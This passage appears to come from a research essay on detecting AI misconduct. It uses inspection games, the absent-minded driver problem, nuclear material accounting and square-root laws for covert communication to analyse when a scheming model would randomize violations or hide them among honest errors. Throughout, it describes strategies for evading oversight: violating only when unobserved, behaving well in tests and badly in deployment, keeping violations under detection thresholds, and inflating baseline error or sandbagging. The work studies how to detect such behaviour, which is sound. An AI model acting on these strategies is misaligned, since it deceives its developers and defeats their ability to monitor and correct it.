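More serious violations can push the score in the wrong direction. If a violation throws the outcome off ten times as far as a slip in the single task with 10% slips and 0.1% randomized violations, squaring makes each violation count a hundred times as much. The violations then cause half of the total error, 0.1 out of 0.2. But they are too rare to shift the average outcome much, so bias² is only 0.012 and error-incoherence rises to 0.94. By Hägele and colleagues' interpretation, this model is more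 of a hot mess than it would be without the violations.

### What the score can detect

The same formula shows that the measure works for consistent failures. If a system pursues a wrong aim that spoils the outcome of every run, e is 1 and error-incoherence is 0. Rare random violations cannot produce a low score. For a single task scored by squared error, a value below 0.1 means that more than 90% of runs went wrong. For a set of unit tests, a low value means that most failures come from tests the code fails nearly every time, which developers can inspect. They may find a model that never learned the task or one that tampers with the tests whenever it can.

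The error-incoherence score depends on whether developers measure the outcome the agent aims for or the method it uses. Suppose an agent makes its log unreadable in every run, but deletes, empties, encrypts or overwrites the file in a quarter of the runs each. If the developers check whether the log is readable, they find an error in every run, and error-incoherence is 0. If they record each of the four methods separately, each appears in 25% of runs, and error-incoherence is 0.75.

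## What game theory says about violating at random

A schemer that broke rules at random would have the same error-incoherence as a careless system that erred equally often, but that alone doesn't give the schemer a reason to randomize. It could also comply, violate at every opportunity, or wait for a sign that nobody is checking. Game theorists have analyzed this kind of choice since the 1960s, when they began to model inspections under arms-control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys how the models spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

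### One task and one possible check

Suppose an agent has one task, and its developers can either read the log of the run or not. The agent can comply or commit a violation, and each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the developers'. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Developers check | Developers don't check |
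|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −4, −0.3 | 1, −1 |

The developers lose 0.1 in wasted time when they check an agent that has complied. They lose 1 from a violation they miss but only 0.3 from one they catch, because they can limit the damage. The agent gains 1 from a violation the developers miss. If they catch the violation, they retrain the agent, and it loses 4.

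Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the developers always check, the agent's best choice is to comply. But if the agent always complies, checking is wasted effort, so the developers will stop. The agent's best choice is then to violate, which gives the developers a reason to check again.

The way out is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In this game the only equilibrium is mixed. To find it, Rasmusen (2005) recommends what textbooks call the payoff-equating method, which sets each side's probabilities so that the other side's two choices pay the same. Let p be the probability that the developers check and v the probability that the agent violates. The agent's two choices pay the same when

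(1 − p) − 4p = 0, so p = 0.2

and the developers' two choices pay the same when

−0.1(1 − v) − 0.3v = −v, so v = 0.125

The developers check one run in five, and the agent violates in one in eight. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent would commit about 125 violations and the developers would catch about 25 of them.

If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the agent's equation becomes (1 − p) − 9p = 0, so the developers check only one run in ten. The developers' equation doesn't include the agent's penalty, so it stays the same, and the agent still violates in one run out of eight. The developers check less, but they now catch only 12 or 13 of the 125 violations. Making checks less burdensome for the developers does reduce violations. If this raised their payoff from every check by 0.05, whatever the check found, the agent would violate in one run out of 16.

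### What the violator gains from randomness

In this equilibrium the agent gains nothing by randomizing. When the developers check 20% of runs at random, the agent's average payoff is 0 whether it violates at random in one run out of eight, always complies, always violates, or violates on a fixed schedule.

The rate of one in eight matters only because the developers would respond to a different rate. If they learned that the agent was violating in 20% of runs, they would lose an average of 0.14 per run by checking and 0.2 by not checking, so they would check every run. The agent would then lose 0.8 per run. If it violated in only 5% of runs, the developers would stop checking, and the agent could gain by violating more.

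Likewise, unpredictable timing protects the agent only from developers who look for patterns and act on them. An agent that violated in exactly every eighth run would do no worse than a random one if developers kept choosing which runs to check at random. But developers who spotted the pattern would check every eighth run and catch every violation.

Even that protection is limited, because the agent's mixture in the inspection game doesn't guarantee it an average of zero, as Odd's half-and-half mixture does in matching pennies. If the developers suddenly began to check every run, an agent that violated in one out of eight would lose an average of 0.5 per run, while an agent that always complied would still get 0. The agent's mixture lacks this guarantee because its probabilities depend on the developers' payoffs, not its own. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves that in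 a broad family of inspection games, each side's equilibrium strategy is the one that holds down the other side's payoff.

A cautious schemer in this position would therefore comply, since it would get the same average payoff without the risk. If the inspector isn't adjusting at all, one fixed choice usually beats every mixture. With the penalty at 4 and developers who check 10% of runs out of habit, an agent that always violates averages 0.5 per run, while one that violates in one run out of eight averages about 0.06. If the developers check 30% of runs, each violation loses 0.5 on average, so never violating is best.

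### An inspector who announces the rule

The developers can do much better if they move first. Suppose they announce that they will check 21% of runs, chosen at random, and set up the system so that they can't back out. The agent's average payoff from a violation is now 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05, so it complies every time. The developers lose only the effort of checking, which averages 0.021 per run, compared with a loss of 0.125 in the equilibrium without an announcement.

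This is inspector leadership, which goes back to Maschler's (1966) *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Maschler assumes that only the inspector can announce a strategy, because the inspectee has promised to follow the rules and can't openly threaten to break them. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel with known odds that determines whether an inspection takes place in each period.

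If the inspector checked exactly 20% of runs, the agent would be indifferent between complying and violating, so the inspector checks slightly more. The margin can be arbitrarily small, so the developers' loss can be arbitrarily close to 0.02. Penalties also become useful again. With a penalty of 9, checking just over 10% of runs is enough to deter violations, and the developers' loss falls to about 0.01.

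This works only if the developers can't go back on their commitment. Once the agent always complies, checks find nothing, so developers who were free to reconsider would stop checking. An agent that foresaw this would ignore the announcement. The developers must also know roughly what a violation is worth to the agent. If g is its gain from an unseen violation and L is its loss when the developers catch it, they have to check more than g/(g + L) of the runs. In the example, g is 1 and L is 4, so the threshold is 20%. If g were 16, they would have to check more than 80%. A checking rate that deters minor violations may therefore not deter one that would get a system permanently out of its developers' control.

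### Three periods and one inspection

Real inspectors often have a fixed number of inspections to spread over time, and the inspectee can see when each one happens. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analyzed this situation for the RAND Corporation in 1962, with arms-control agreements in mind. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present it as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

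One version of the game has three periods, one inspection and an inspectee who wants to commit one violation. The inspectee gains 1 if the violation goes unseen and loses 1 if the inspector is there. The inspector's payoffs are the opposite. Working backwards from the last period gives the solution.

In the last period, if the inspector still has the inspection, the inspector uses it and the inspectee complies. If the inspection has already been used, the inspectee violates safely and gains 1.

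With two periods left and the inspection unused, let p again be the probability of an inspection now. Violating now gives the inspectee an average payoff of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Complying now gives 1 if the inspector comes, because the inspectee can then violate safely in the last period, and 0 if not, for an average of p. The two averages are equal at p = 1/3, where the inspectee's expected payoff is 1/3.

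With three periods left, violating now again pays 1 − 2p. Complying pays 1 if the inspector comes and leaves the two-period game, worth 1/3, if not:

1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = 1/4

The inspectee's expected payoff from the whole game is 1/2. The same calculation from the inspector's side gives the same probabilities for the violation, 1/4 in the first period and 1/3 in the second if neither side acted in the first. These figures agree with von Stengel's general formula, which covers any number of periods, inspections and intended violations.

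Following every branch of the game shows that the inspectee gets away with the violation 10 times in 16, is caught 2 times in 16, and commits no violation the other 4 times. In five of the ten successes, the inspector has not yet used the inspection, and the inspectee succeeds by chance. In the other five, the inspectee sees the inspection happen and then violates in complete safety, which is a triggered violation by the definitions used here.

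The inspectee benefits a lot from being able to see the inspector. If inspections were secret, the inspector could do no better than pick one of the three periods with equal probability. A violation in any period would then succeed two times out of three, and the inspectee's expected payoff would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

The inspectee stops randomizing if the inspector announces its rule in advance. Suppose the inspector also loses something when it catches a violation, as in the one-task game, because deterrence has failed. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same probabilities as before, the inspectee complies until the inspection has been used and then violates immediately. The inspectee's expected payoff is still 1/2, but the inspector never catches a violation. If the inspector loses 0.3 from a caught violation and 1 from an unseen one, its expected loss falls from 0.74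 to 0.5. An observer who knew when the inspection took place could predict every violation.

### Randomness in the inspector's beliefs

Critics have long objected to mixed equilibria because people rarely seem to toss coins before they act, and because a player who is indifferent between two choices has no reason to pick exactly the probabilities that keep the opponent indifferent. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, answered both objections with a construction economists now call purification.

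The idea is that each player has small private reasons that the other can't see. Suppose the agent's gain from an unseen violation in the one-task game varies from task to task instead of being exactly 1, with every value between 0.9 and 1.1 equally likely. Only the agent knows the gain for the current task. As before, the developers are indifferent about checking when they expect violations in 12.5% of tasks. The gain exceeds 1.075 in 12.5% of tasks, so in equilibrium the agent violates when the gain is above 1.075 and complies when it is below. The developers check 21.2% of runs, the rate at which an agent with a gain of 1.075 breaks even by violating.

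This agent never randomizes. It chooses based on the gain, but the developers can't see the gain, so they have to treat the choice as random. As the range of gains narrows around 1, the rate of checks approaches the original 20%, while the violation rate stays at 12.5%. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like this one, in which nobody randomizes.

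An argument from game theory for "random" violations therefore equally supports triggered ones, because the equilibrium requires only that the inspector can't predict the violation. Rerunning one task with everything held fixed, including whatever determines the gain, would produce the same behavior each time, so this agent's error would be all bias, as with the public-holiday trigger.

Von Stengel gives another example, in which the inspector faces the same odds whether violations in the first two periods cluster or never occur together. The inspectee in the three-period game now intends two violations instead of one. The inspector's best probabilities stay at 1/4 and 1/3, but the inspectee now violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If the inspector stays away in the first period and never learns what happened then, the overall chance of a violation in the second has to be 1/3.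 The inspectee can achieve this by violating in the second period with probability 4/7 if it complied in the first and never if it violated. It can also violate with probability 4/5 if it violated in the first period and never if it complied.

The mixture can also be spread over a population. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) divides taxpayers into habitual compliers, who report honestly whatever the incentives, and strategic taxpayers, who cheat when it pays. Income is either high or low, so the only way to cheat is to report a high income as low. The tax agency decides how many of the low-income reports to audit.

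Suppose half of all taxpayers have high incomes, the extra tax on a high income is $5,000, the fine for cheating is $6,000 and an audit costs $1,000. An audit that catches a cheat brings in $11,000, so audits break even when one in 11 low-income reports is false. That happens when 5% of all taxpayers cheat, because their false reports are mixed with truthful ones from the 50% who have low incomes. If cheating were more common, the agency would audit every low-income report and the strategic taxpayers would stop cheating. If it were rarer, the agency would stop auditing and they would all cheat.

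The 5% doesn't depend on how many taxpayers are strategic. If 20% are, half of those with high incomes cheat, and if 40% are, a quarter do. Graetz and colleagues point out that total cheating would therefore stay the same if strategic attitudes became more common, as long as enough taxpayers were strategic to begin with. In this example at least 10% must be strategic, and at exactly 10% every strategic taxpayer with a high income cheats.

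The agency can't tell whether each strategic taxpayer chooses at random every year whether to cheat, or whether some always cheat and others never do. Both patterns fit the equilibrium equally well. If some AI systems always violated and others never did, their errors would look scattered when pooled, but rerunning each system separately would show which ones were violating.

A larger fine reduces cheating in the tax game, unlike a larger penalty in the one-task game. Raising the fine from $6,000 to $16,000 would cut total cheating from 5% to 2.5%. The tax agency collects the fine, so a larger one makes auditing worthwhile even when fewer reports are false. Developers who retrain a model after a violation collect nothing, so a harsher penalty gives them no more reason to check.

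### The absent-minded driver

In all of these games, the inspectee has at least one choice that does as well as randomizing. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case with no opponent in which randomizing is strictly better.

A driver is heading home on a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. A driver who passes both exits ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver is too absent-minded to remember, on reaching one, whether there was another before it.

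A plan to leave at every exit ends in the disastrous area. A plan to continue at every exit ends at the motel. No fixed plan leads home, because that would require doing different things at two places the driver can't tell apart. But suppose the driver makes a fresh random choice at each exit and continues with probability c. The expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

A fair coin gives 1.25, which already beats the motel. The best value is c = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

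The driver must randomize each choice separately. If the driver tossed one coin before setting off and followed it all the way, the trip would end in the disastrous area or at the motel, and never at home. The driver must also be unable to tell two points on the same journey apart. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce a 1957 result by the mathematician John Isbell showing that a lone decision-maker can gain from randomizing only with this kind of forgetting. Someone who forgets an earlier choice but still knows which decision comes next can always do as well with a fixed plan.

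The example started a dispute about whether the driver would stick to the plan. Given c = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit in two-thirds of all trips, so on arriving at an exit, the driver can reasonably assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. Recalculating the best c with that belief gives 1/3, so the driver seems to want a new plan without having learned anything. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but that this creates no inconsistency.

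The conflict goes away if the driver treats only the present choice as open and assumes that the choice at any other exit will follow the plan. Leaving now then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is the expected payoff of reaching the second exit and following the plan there. The driver is indifferent, just as the agent is in the inspection game, and has no reason to depart from the plan. Unlike in the inspection game, the random plan as a whole has a higher expected payoff than any fixed one.

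### When a test looks like real use

Isbell read such problems as about organizations rather than forgetful people. An organization may have many agents with the same interests who act at different times and can't communicate, so it has to give them all the same instructions. A misaligned model is in a similar position if its copies face some tasks as tests and others in real use. Violating in a test corresponds to leaving at the first exit, because the developers will not release the model. If the model complies everywhere, it ends up at the motel. It gets home only by complying in the test and violating afterwards, and no fixed rule can achieve this if the model can't tell the two apart.

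*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who tests an AI system several times before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned system gains if it takes a bad action in deployment and loses if it takes a good one. The tests affect its payoff only by influencing the developer's decision. The developer makes the tests look exactly like deployment and resets the system's memory after each one, so the system can't tell whether it is being tested. If it always takes the bad action, it fails the tests, and if it always takes the good one, it is deployed but loses. If it randomizes between the two, it has some chance of passing every test and then taking the bad action in deployment, so it can expect to gain on average.

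The developer benefits from this too. Each test gives the system another chance to reveal itself, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect, in which a misaligned system that passes by luck still takes the good action part of the time in deployment because it can't tell that the tests are over. If the developer wants to deploy only aligned systems and insists on a clean record, the probability of detecting a misaligned one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. This holds even if the developer can't commit to a testing policy in advance.

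If a system remembers its earlier tests, the developer can still keep it guessing by drawing the number of tests at random, so that any task might be the real one. But the system does not need to randomize its own behavior. If every number of tests up to some maximum is equally likely and the developer deploys only after a clean record, the system's best response is to take the bad action immediately. This method also requires commitment. Without it, Chen and colleagues find, the developer learns nothing useful from the tests. A misaligned system would then behave well until the last possible task, which it would recognize, and take the bad action there.

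A model therefore resembles the driver only under fairly strict conditions. It must be unable to tell tests from real use, its copies must be unable to pass information to each other, and it must care about what happens after release. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external memory aid, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks can count its tests, just as a driver with a notebook could count exits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also links such problems to AI testing, and that link likewise depends on the agent being unable to tell the real world from a simulation.

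Most models will be somewhere in between, with some clues about where they are. For that case, Kovařík and colleagues analyze a simple situation in which each task either reveals its nature completely or gives nothing away. A misaligned system complies when it knows it is in a test and violates when it knows it isn't. What it does in the unclear cases depends on where the clues tend to appear:

- If real use often gives itself away, an unclear task is probably a test. The system can afford to comply in every unclear case and wait for a sure sign. It then passes any number of tests, and adding more doesn't help the developers.
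- If tests often give themselves away and real use rarely does, an unclear task is probably real. The system violates in every unclear case, and the developers can catch it whenever a test happens to be convincing.
- Between these extremes, it may do best to mix.

Randomizing is thus only one of three possibilities, even for a system with imperfect information. The result also limits a more hopeful finding by Chen and colleagues that testing can still expose misaligned systems when there are partial clues. They assume that every sign the system might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum frequency, so the finding does not cover signs that never appear in tests.

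Clues that a model is being tested can come from the task or from the setting in which the model does it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes safety tests at the UK AI Security Institute, separates the two using records of the institute's everyday use of a coding agent. If the tests contain the same tasks as real use, an odd task will make a model suspicious in both, so its suspicion won't help it tell them apart. But differences in the setting, such as file names that exist only in the test environment, would let it behave differently in tests.

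### Conditions for and against randomizing

The table puts these results in terms of what an observer would find when rerunning a schemer's tasks.

| Situation | Does randomizing help the schemer? | Pattern in the violations |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector checks at a fixed rate, too low to deter | No, violating every time pays more | Steady |
| The inspector has committed to a rate high enough to deter | No, complying pays more | None |
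| The inspector looks for patterns and adapts | It prevents exploitation, but complying may pay as much | Scattered, though private reasons may explain them |
| The schemer can read when nobody is checking | No, waiting for the cue pays more | Steady if the cue is held fixed, scattered if it varies |
| Tests and real use look alike and copies share no memory | Yes, it can beat every fixed rule | Scattered, in tests as well |

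A schemer's best strategy also depends on how many violations it needs. If it needs only one decisive act, an inspector has no earlier pattern to learn from, so the schemer has less need to disguise its timing and more reason to wait for a good moment. If it needs many, the risk of being caught accumulates. When inspectors randomly check 20% of runs, the schemer has only about an 11% chance of committing ten violations unseen, and its plan fails the first time it is caught if that leads to retraining.

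Having many opportunities can also make a violator almost certain to violate. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days to get rid of them. Dumping a load in the river costs nothing unless the inspector is there, in which case the firm pays a fine and carries on. Legal disposal costs half as much as the fine. The inspector can come on only one day, and the inspector's best policy is to come on the first day with probability one half. By their formula, the firm's best policy on that day is to dump in all but about one in 500,000 such games. The probability of dumping gets close to one half only when two days are left. The firm plays a mixed strategy throughout, but for most of the 20 days its record would look like that of a firm that always dumps.

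Randomizing works badly when several copies of a model have to act together. If five database agents decide by majority vote and each independently violates in 1% of its nightly runs, at least three will violate on the same night only about once in 100,000 nights. A schemer whose copies can't communicate would therefore favor a shared cue for any harm that needs cooperation, and could use independent random choices only for harm that one copy can do alone.

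All of these models also assume that an inspector who sees a violation recognizes it as one. They therefore leave out what would be the main benefit of deliberate noise, which is that a violation could pass for an honest mistake. The size of that benefit depends on how much error the inspector already expects.

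## How much misconduct ordinary error can hide

If an inspector expects no honest errors, a violation can't pass for one. Suppose the database agent never deletes a log by mistake, so every deletion is a violation. The first deletion the developers see then proves misconduct, and the agent can escape notice only by deleting logs so rarely that none of the tests includes a deletion.

### A clean record

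If the agent deletes the log in a share p of its runs, the chance that it deletes none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p is above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n runs without a deletion rule out, at 95% confidence, only deletion rates above about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death. They credit it to Hanley and state it for n above 30.

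After 1,000 clean test runs, the developers can exclude rates above 0.3%. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 deletions. To lower that ceiling to three deletions, the developers would need a million clean tests. The true rate may be anywhere below the ceiling, including zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, regulators want companies to use 3/n (here, 3/1,000) to label the frequency of some side effects discovered only after a drug's launch, which can make them look more common than they are.

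As before, a clean record says nothing about a violation whose trigger never appears in a test.

When violations are rare, seeing one is much stronger evidence than seeing none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the hypothesis that an AI system produces harmful outputs at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. It measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, a clean record of 520 trials gives less than 0.04 bits in favor of the safer hypothesis, while a single harmful output in those trials gives 0.96 bits against it. When harms are more common, the clean record becomes the stronger evidence. Once the higher rate is above about 0.27%, even a single harmful output in 520 trials favors the safer hypothesis, because the higher rate would produce more than one on average.

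### Missing plutonium

Most inspectors have to allow for honest error, and those who guard nuclear material have studied the problem for decades. They want to know whether the operator of a plant has diverted (secretly removed) some of it. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, start from the fact that material can't simply vanish. The inspector takes the stock at the start of a period, adds the net inflow and subtracts the stock at the end. Accountants call the result material unaccounted for, or MUF:

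MUF = beginning stock + net inflow − ending stock

With perfect measurements, an honest operator's MUF would always be zero, but measurement errors push it above or below zero. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that MUF follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its mean is zero if the operator is honest and μ if the operator has diverted an amount μ.

The inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more diversions but also accuses more honest operators. If the inspector accepts false alarms in 5% of honest periods, the threshold is 1.645σ, and the chance of catching a diversion, which statisticians call the power of the test, is

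power = Φ(μ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Amount diverted | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| 1σ | 26% |
| 2σ | 64% |
| 3σ | 91% |

*The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting* (Siri, Ruderman and Dresher, 1978) gives realistic figures for a small plutonium plant that handles 864 kilograms a year. The plant's σ is 300 grams, so this test would usually miss a theft of 300 grams and usually catch one of 900 grams.

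The operator also knows that a test is coming. In the table of payoffs, the operator's comes first and the inspector's second.

| | Operator is honest | Operator diverts |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Alarm | −h, −e | −b, −a |

The parameters a, b, e and h are all positive. An alarm hurts a guilty operator more than an innocent one (b is larger than h), and the inspector prefers either kind of alarm to a missed diversion (e and a are below 1). As in the game without measurement error, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium the operator diverts with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

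In an invented example, h and e are 0.2, b is 1, a is 0.5, and the operator wants an amount equal to 2σ. Under Avenhaus and Zamir's equations, the inspector sets the threshold just below 2σ, raises false alarms in 2.3% of honest periods and catches half of all diversions. The operator diverts about 5% of the time. If the measurements become twice as noisy, the same amount is only 1σ. The inspector still catches about half of all diversions, but false alarms rise to 17% and the operator diverts 20% of the time. To deter the operator as much as before, the inspector has to accuse more honest operators, and is willing to do that only if diversion is common enough to justify it. More honest error therefore makes violations more common as well as harder to detect.

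As Avenhaus and Zamir point out, an inspector who commits to a strategy in advance still deters the operator, but must keep raising alarms that are all false because the operator is complying.

### Many small thefts

An operator might try to escape the test by taking a little material in each period. Avenhaus and Zamir analyze an operator who needs to divert a fixed total and decides in advance how to divide it across periods. If the timing of detection doesn't matter, the inspector's best test uses only the total material unaccounted for (MUF) across all periods. The operator has a single best way to divide the theft, so only the decision whether to divert is random.

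Suppose there are 16 periods with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator takes 0.75 in every period. An inspector who tests each period separately, and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, catches the theft only about 32% of the time. Over all 16 periods, the thefts add up to 12, while the standard deviation of the total error is only 4, because independent errors partly cancel. The total theft is therefore three standard deviations, and an inspector who tests the total catches it 91% of the time.

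The sum has an even bigger advantage in real accounts. If the staff overestimate the stock's weight at the end of March, March's MUF comes out too low and April's too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the total.

In the terms used for AI errors, a diversion hidden inside each measurement is bias, and it may be a very small part of the error. If the operator takes 0.1 per period and the measurement noise has a variance of 1, bias² is 0.01 and error-incoherence, the share of squared error that comes from variance, is 0.99. But after 2,500 periods the thefts add up to 250, while the standard deviation of the total error is 50. An inspector who adds up the errors, keeping their signs, will almost certainly find the theft.

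Avenhaus and Zamir assume that stealing less than the full amount is worthless to the operator. If smaller thefts also have value, the operator may randomize the amount too. Siri and colleagues consider a diverter who wants to do as much damage as possible and knows that the alarm goes off at 573 grams. The diverter's best strategy is to take nothing with probability 37%, 330 grams with probability 50% and 3 kilograms with probability 12%. The alarm catches about a fifth of the small thefts and practically all of the large ones. Siri and colleagues advise the inspector to randomize the threshold as well, so that nobody can tailor a theft to it.

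### When the inspector can't wait

A test that adds up all the periods has to wait until the end, which may be too late. Avenhaus and Zamir's second model has two periods, and the inspector loses more if the operator takes more in the first. The operator can also stop after seeing the first reading. The inspector now has a reason to raise an alarm after one period, and generally gives the first reading less weight than the second in the final test.

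Avenhaus and Zamir could not solve this game exactly, so they computed a simple kind of equilibrium numerically. In this equilibrium, the operator never uses the option to stop, because any first reading high enough to make stopping attractive also sets off the alarm. In one set of games, when they raised the inspector's penalty for a late discovery from 0.05 to 0.6, the operator took 32% of the total in the first period instead of half. But the probability of a diversion and the inspector's chance of missing one both stayed at about 60%, while false alarms rose from 8% to 11%.

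If the inspector can test only once and the violator wants to go undetected for as long as possible, the violator chooses at random when to start. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, use the example of a plant that saves money for as long as it pollutes a river. With a perfect test, the plant starts polluting immediately with probability 37% and otherwise picks a later time at random. With a test that has 5% false alarms and catches 64% of violations, their formula gives a 53% probability of starting immediately. The plant's managers can't see the inspection unless it produces an alarm. If a false alarm occurs before they have started polluting, they know the only inspection is over and start at once, so the inspector's own mistake triggers the violation.

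### From kilograms to error rates

Slips don't cancel out when developers add them up, as positive and negative weighing errors can, because a deleted log counts as one error whether the cause was a slip or a violation. The developers therefore have to look for more errors than they would expect from slips alone.

Suppose they know that an honest agent slips in 5% of runs, and they want to notice if violations push the error rate up to 6%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the excess. With p₀ for the honest rate and p₁ for the higher one, the standard formula for the number of trials is

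n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which comes to about 3,100. The table compares this with an agent that never slips, where a single deletion is proof.

| Honest slip rate | Added by violations | Trials for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 160 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 1% | 3,100 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 296,000 |

Violations that are ten times rarer take ten times as many trials to detect if there are no slips, and almost a hundred times as many if there are. These figures also assume that the developers know the 5% slip rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from an equally large set of runs by a trusted system, telling 6% from 5% takes about 6,400 runs of each system.

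The same numbers limit what an agent can hide. About 31 violations among 3,100 runs would have a one-in-five chance of escaping this test. About 300 violations among 296,000 runs would have the same chance, so an agent with almost a hundred times as many runs can hide only about ten times as many violations.

### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a general version of this limit for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie hears static with variance σ². Over n time slots, the static's total energy averages nσ² and typically deviates from that by an amount proportional to √n. Alice can hide only within that margin, which limits her to a number of bits proportional to √n. If her message grows faster than √n, then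 as n increases, either Willie detects her with near certainty or Bob can't reliably read the message. Willie can catch her by measuring only the total energy, provided he knows how strong the static is.

Suppose Alice wants Willie to do little better than guess, so that his chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 90%. Over a million slots, the proof guarantees this if her signal is at most about 0.028% as strong as the static. Over 100 million slots, that figure falls to about 0.0028%. As the number of slots grows, Alice can hide more in total, but what she hides is a shrinking share of what Willie hears, approaching zero.

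The square-root law can apply outside radio because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an honest pattern and a slightly altered one grows with the square of the alteration. If a violator halves the rate of violations, each observation gives the inspector a quarter as much evidence. Bash and colleagues use this to explain why a square-root law also holds for messages hidden in digital images. It is also why the number of trials in the table rises a hundredfold when the excess shrinks to a tenth. The exception is a channel without noise, where Alice can't hide a message at all. Similarly, an agent that never makes ordinary errors can't hide misconduct among them.

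An inspector can also reduce the noise by subtracting the part he can predict. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), Willie does this first, so only the remaining noise limits what he can detect. The amount Alice can hide is proportional to the variance of that remaining noise. Suppose the database agent deletes files by honest mistake only on the tenth of databases that contain damaged files, and does so half the time there. Its overall error rate is 5%, but a single deletion on any other database would be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

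### Where the baseline comes from

All of these limits assume that the inspector knows how often an honest system errs. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases in which more observations don't remove the uncertainty about the noise. In such cases Alice may be able to send at a constant rate, so the hidden amount grows in proportion to n. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that this can happen even if Willie knows upper and lower bounds for the noise, because he "does not have a constant baseline of noise for comparison".

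Suppose the developers know only that an honest agent makes errors in 4% to 6% of runs. If this agent's true error rate is 4%, it could add violations in another 2% of runs, or 20,000 in a million, and still look honest however many runs the developers collect. If the error rate were known to be exactly 5%, an agent that added about 540 violations over a million runs would have only a one-in-five chance of escaping the test.

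The agent has this much room only if its own slip rate happens to be low. If it already slips in 6% of runs, any violations would push it over the limit. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) raises the same objection to earlier results on radio, which assumed that the noise was at the worst level for the warden, and argues for averaging over the possible levels instead. The warden's ignorance also doesn't always help the sender this much. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) mentions work in which a warden who didn't know the channel's statistics still limited the sender to the same order of hidden messages.

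In a nuclear plant, an inspector can check a scale with weights of known mass, and the operator's intentions don't affect the result. Even there, the normal amount of error is uncertain, because some errors come from unmeasured side streams and human mistakes. Siri and colleagues note that material unaccounted for (MUF) is generally not normally distributed in real plants, and that working out its distribution requires knowing how each plant runs.

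Developers usually estimate an AI model's error rate from its past behavior. If the model was already breaking rules at random while they collected that record, they would count those violations as part of its normal error rate. The model could also make extra mistakes on purpose during that period, which would raise the baseline against which they judge its later behavior. Developers can compare it with another model, but the two models' rates of honest error may well differ by more than the misconduct would add.

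Tests for deliberate underperformance have the same weakness. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) tests seven models for selective underperformance, using observed task performance as the baseline for what a model can do. A model that also held back during the baseline measurement would look less capable than it is, and its later failures would look more like ordinary errors.

The same study compares how often two other kinds of misbehavior occur under two conditions. This comparison needs no honest baseline, since the model's ordinary errors should be about equally common in both. It can reveal violations that depend on a cue present in only one condition, but randomized violations that are equally common in both cancel out along with the ordinary errors.

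## Laboratory experiments on people and animals under inspection

Experimenters have tested the predictions of inspection games by paying people, and rewarding animals, to play them. The results bear on three separate claims: that the overall rate of violations matches the equilibrium, that the order of choices has no pattern, and that the players intend to be unpredictable. An employee who works every fourth round and shirks in the rest matches a predicted violation rate of 75%, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every violation.

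### The rate of violations

Players usually respond to incentives, but often miss the predicted rates by a wide margin. For *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) recruited 178 people, 34 of whom played the basic game. The table lists the employee's payoff first and the employer's second.

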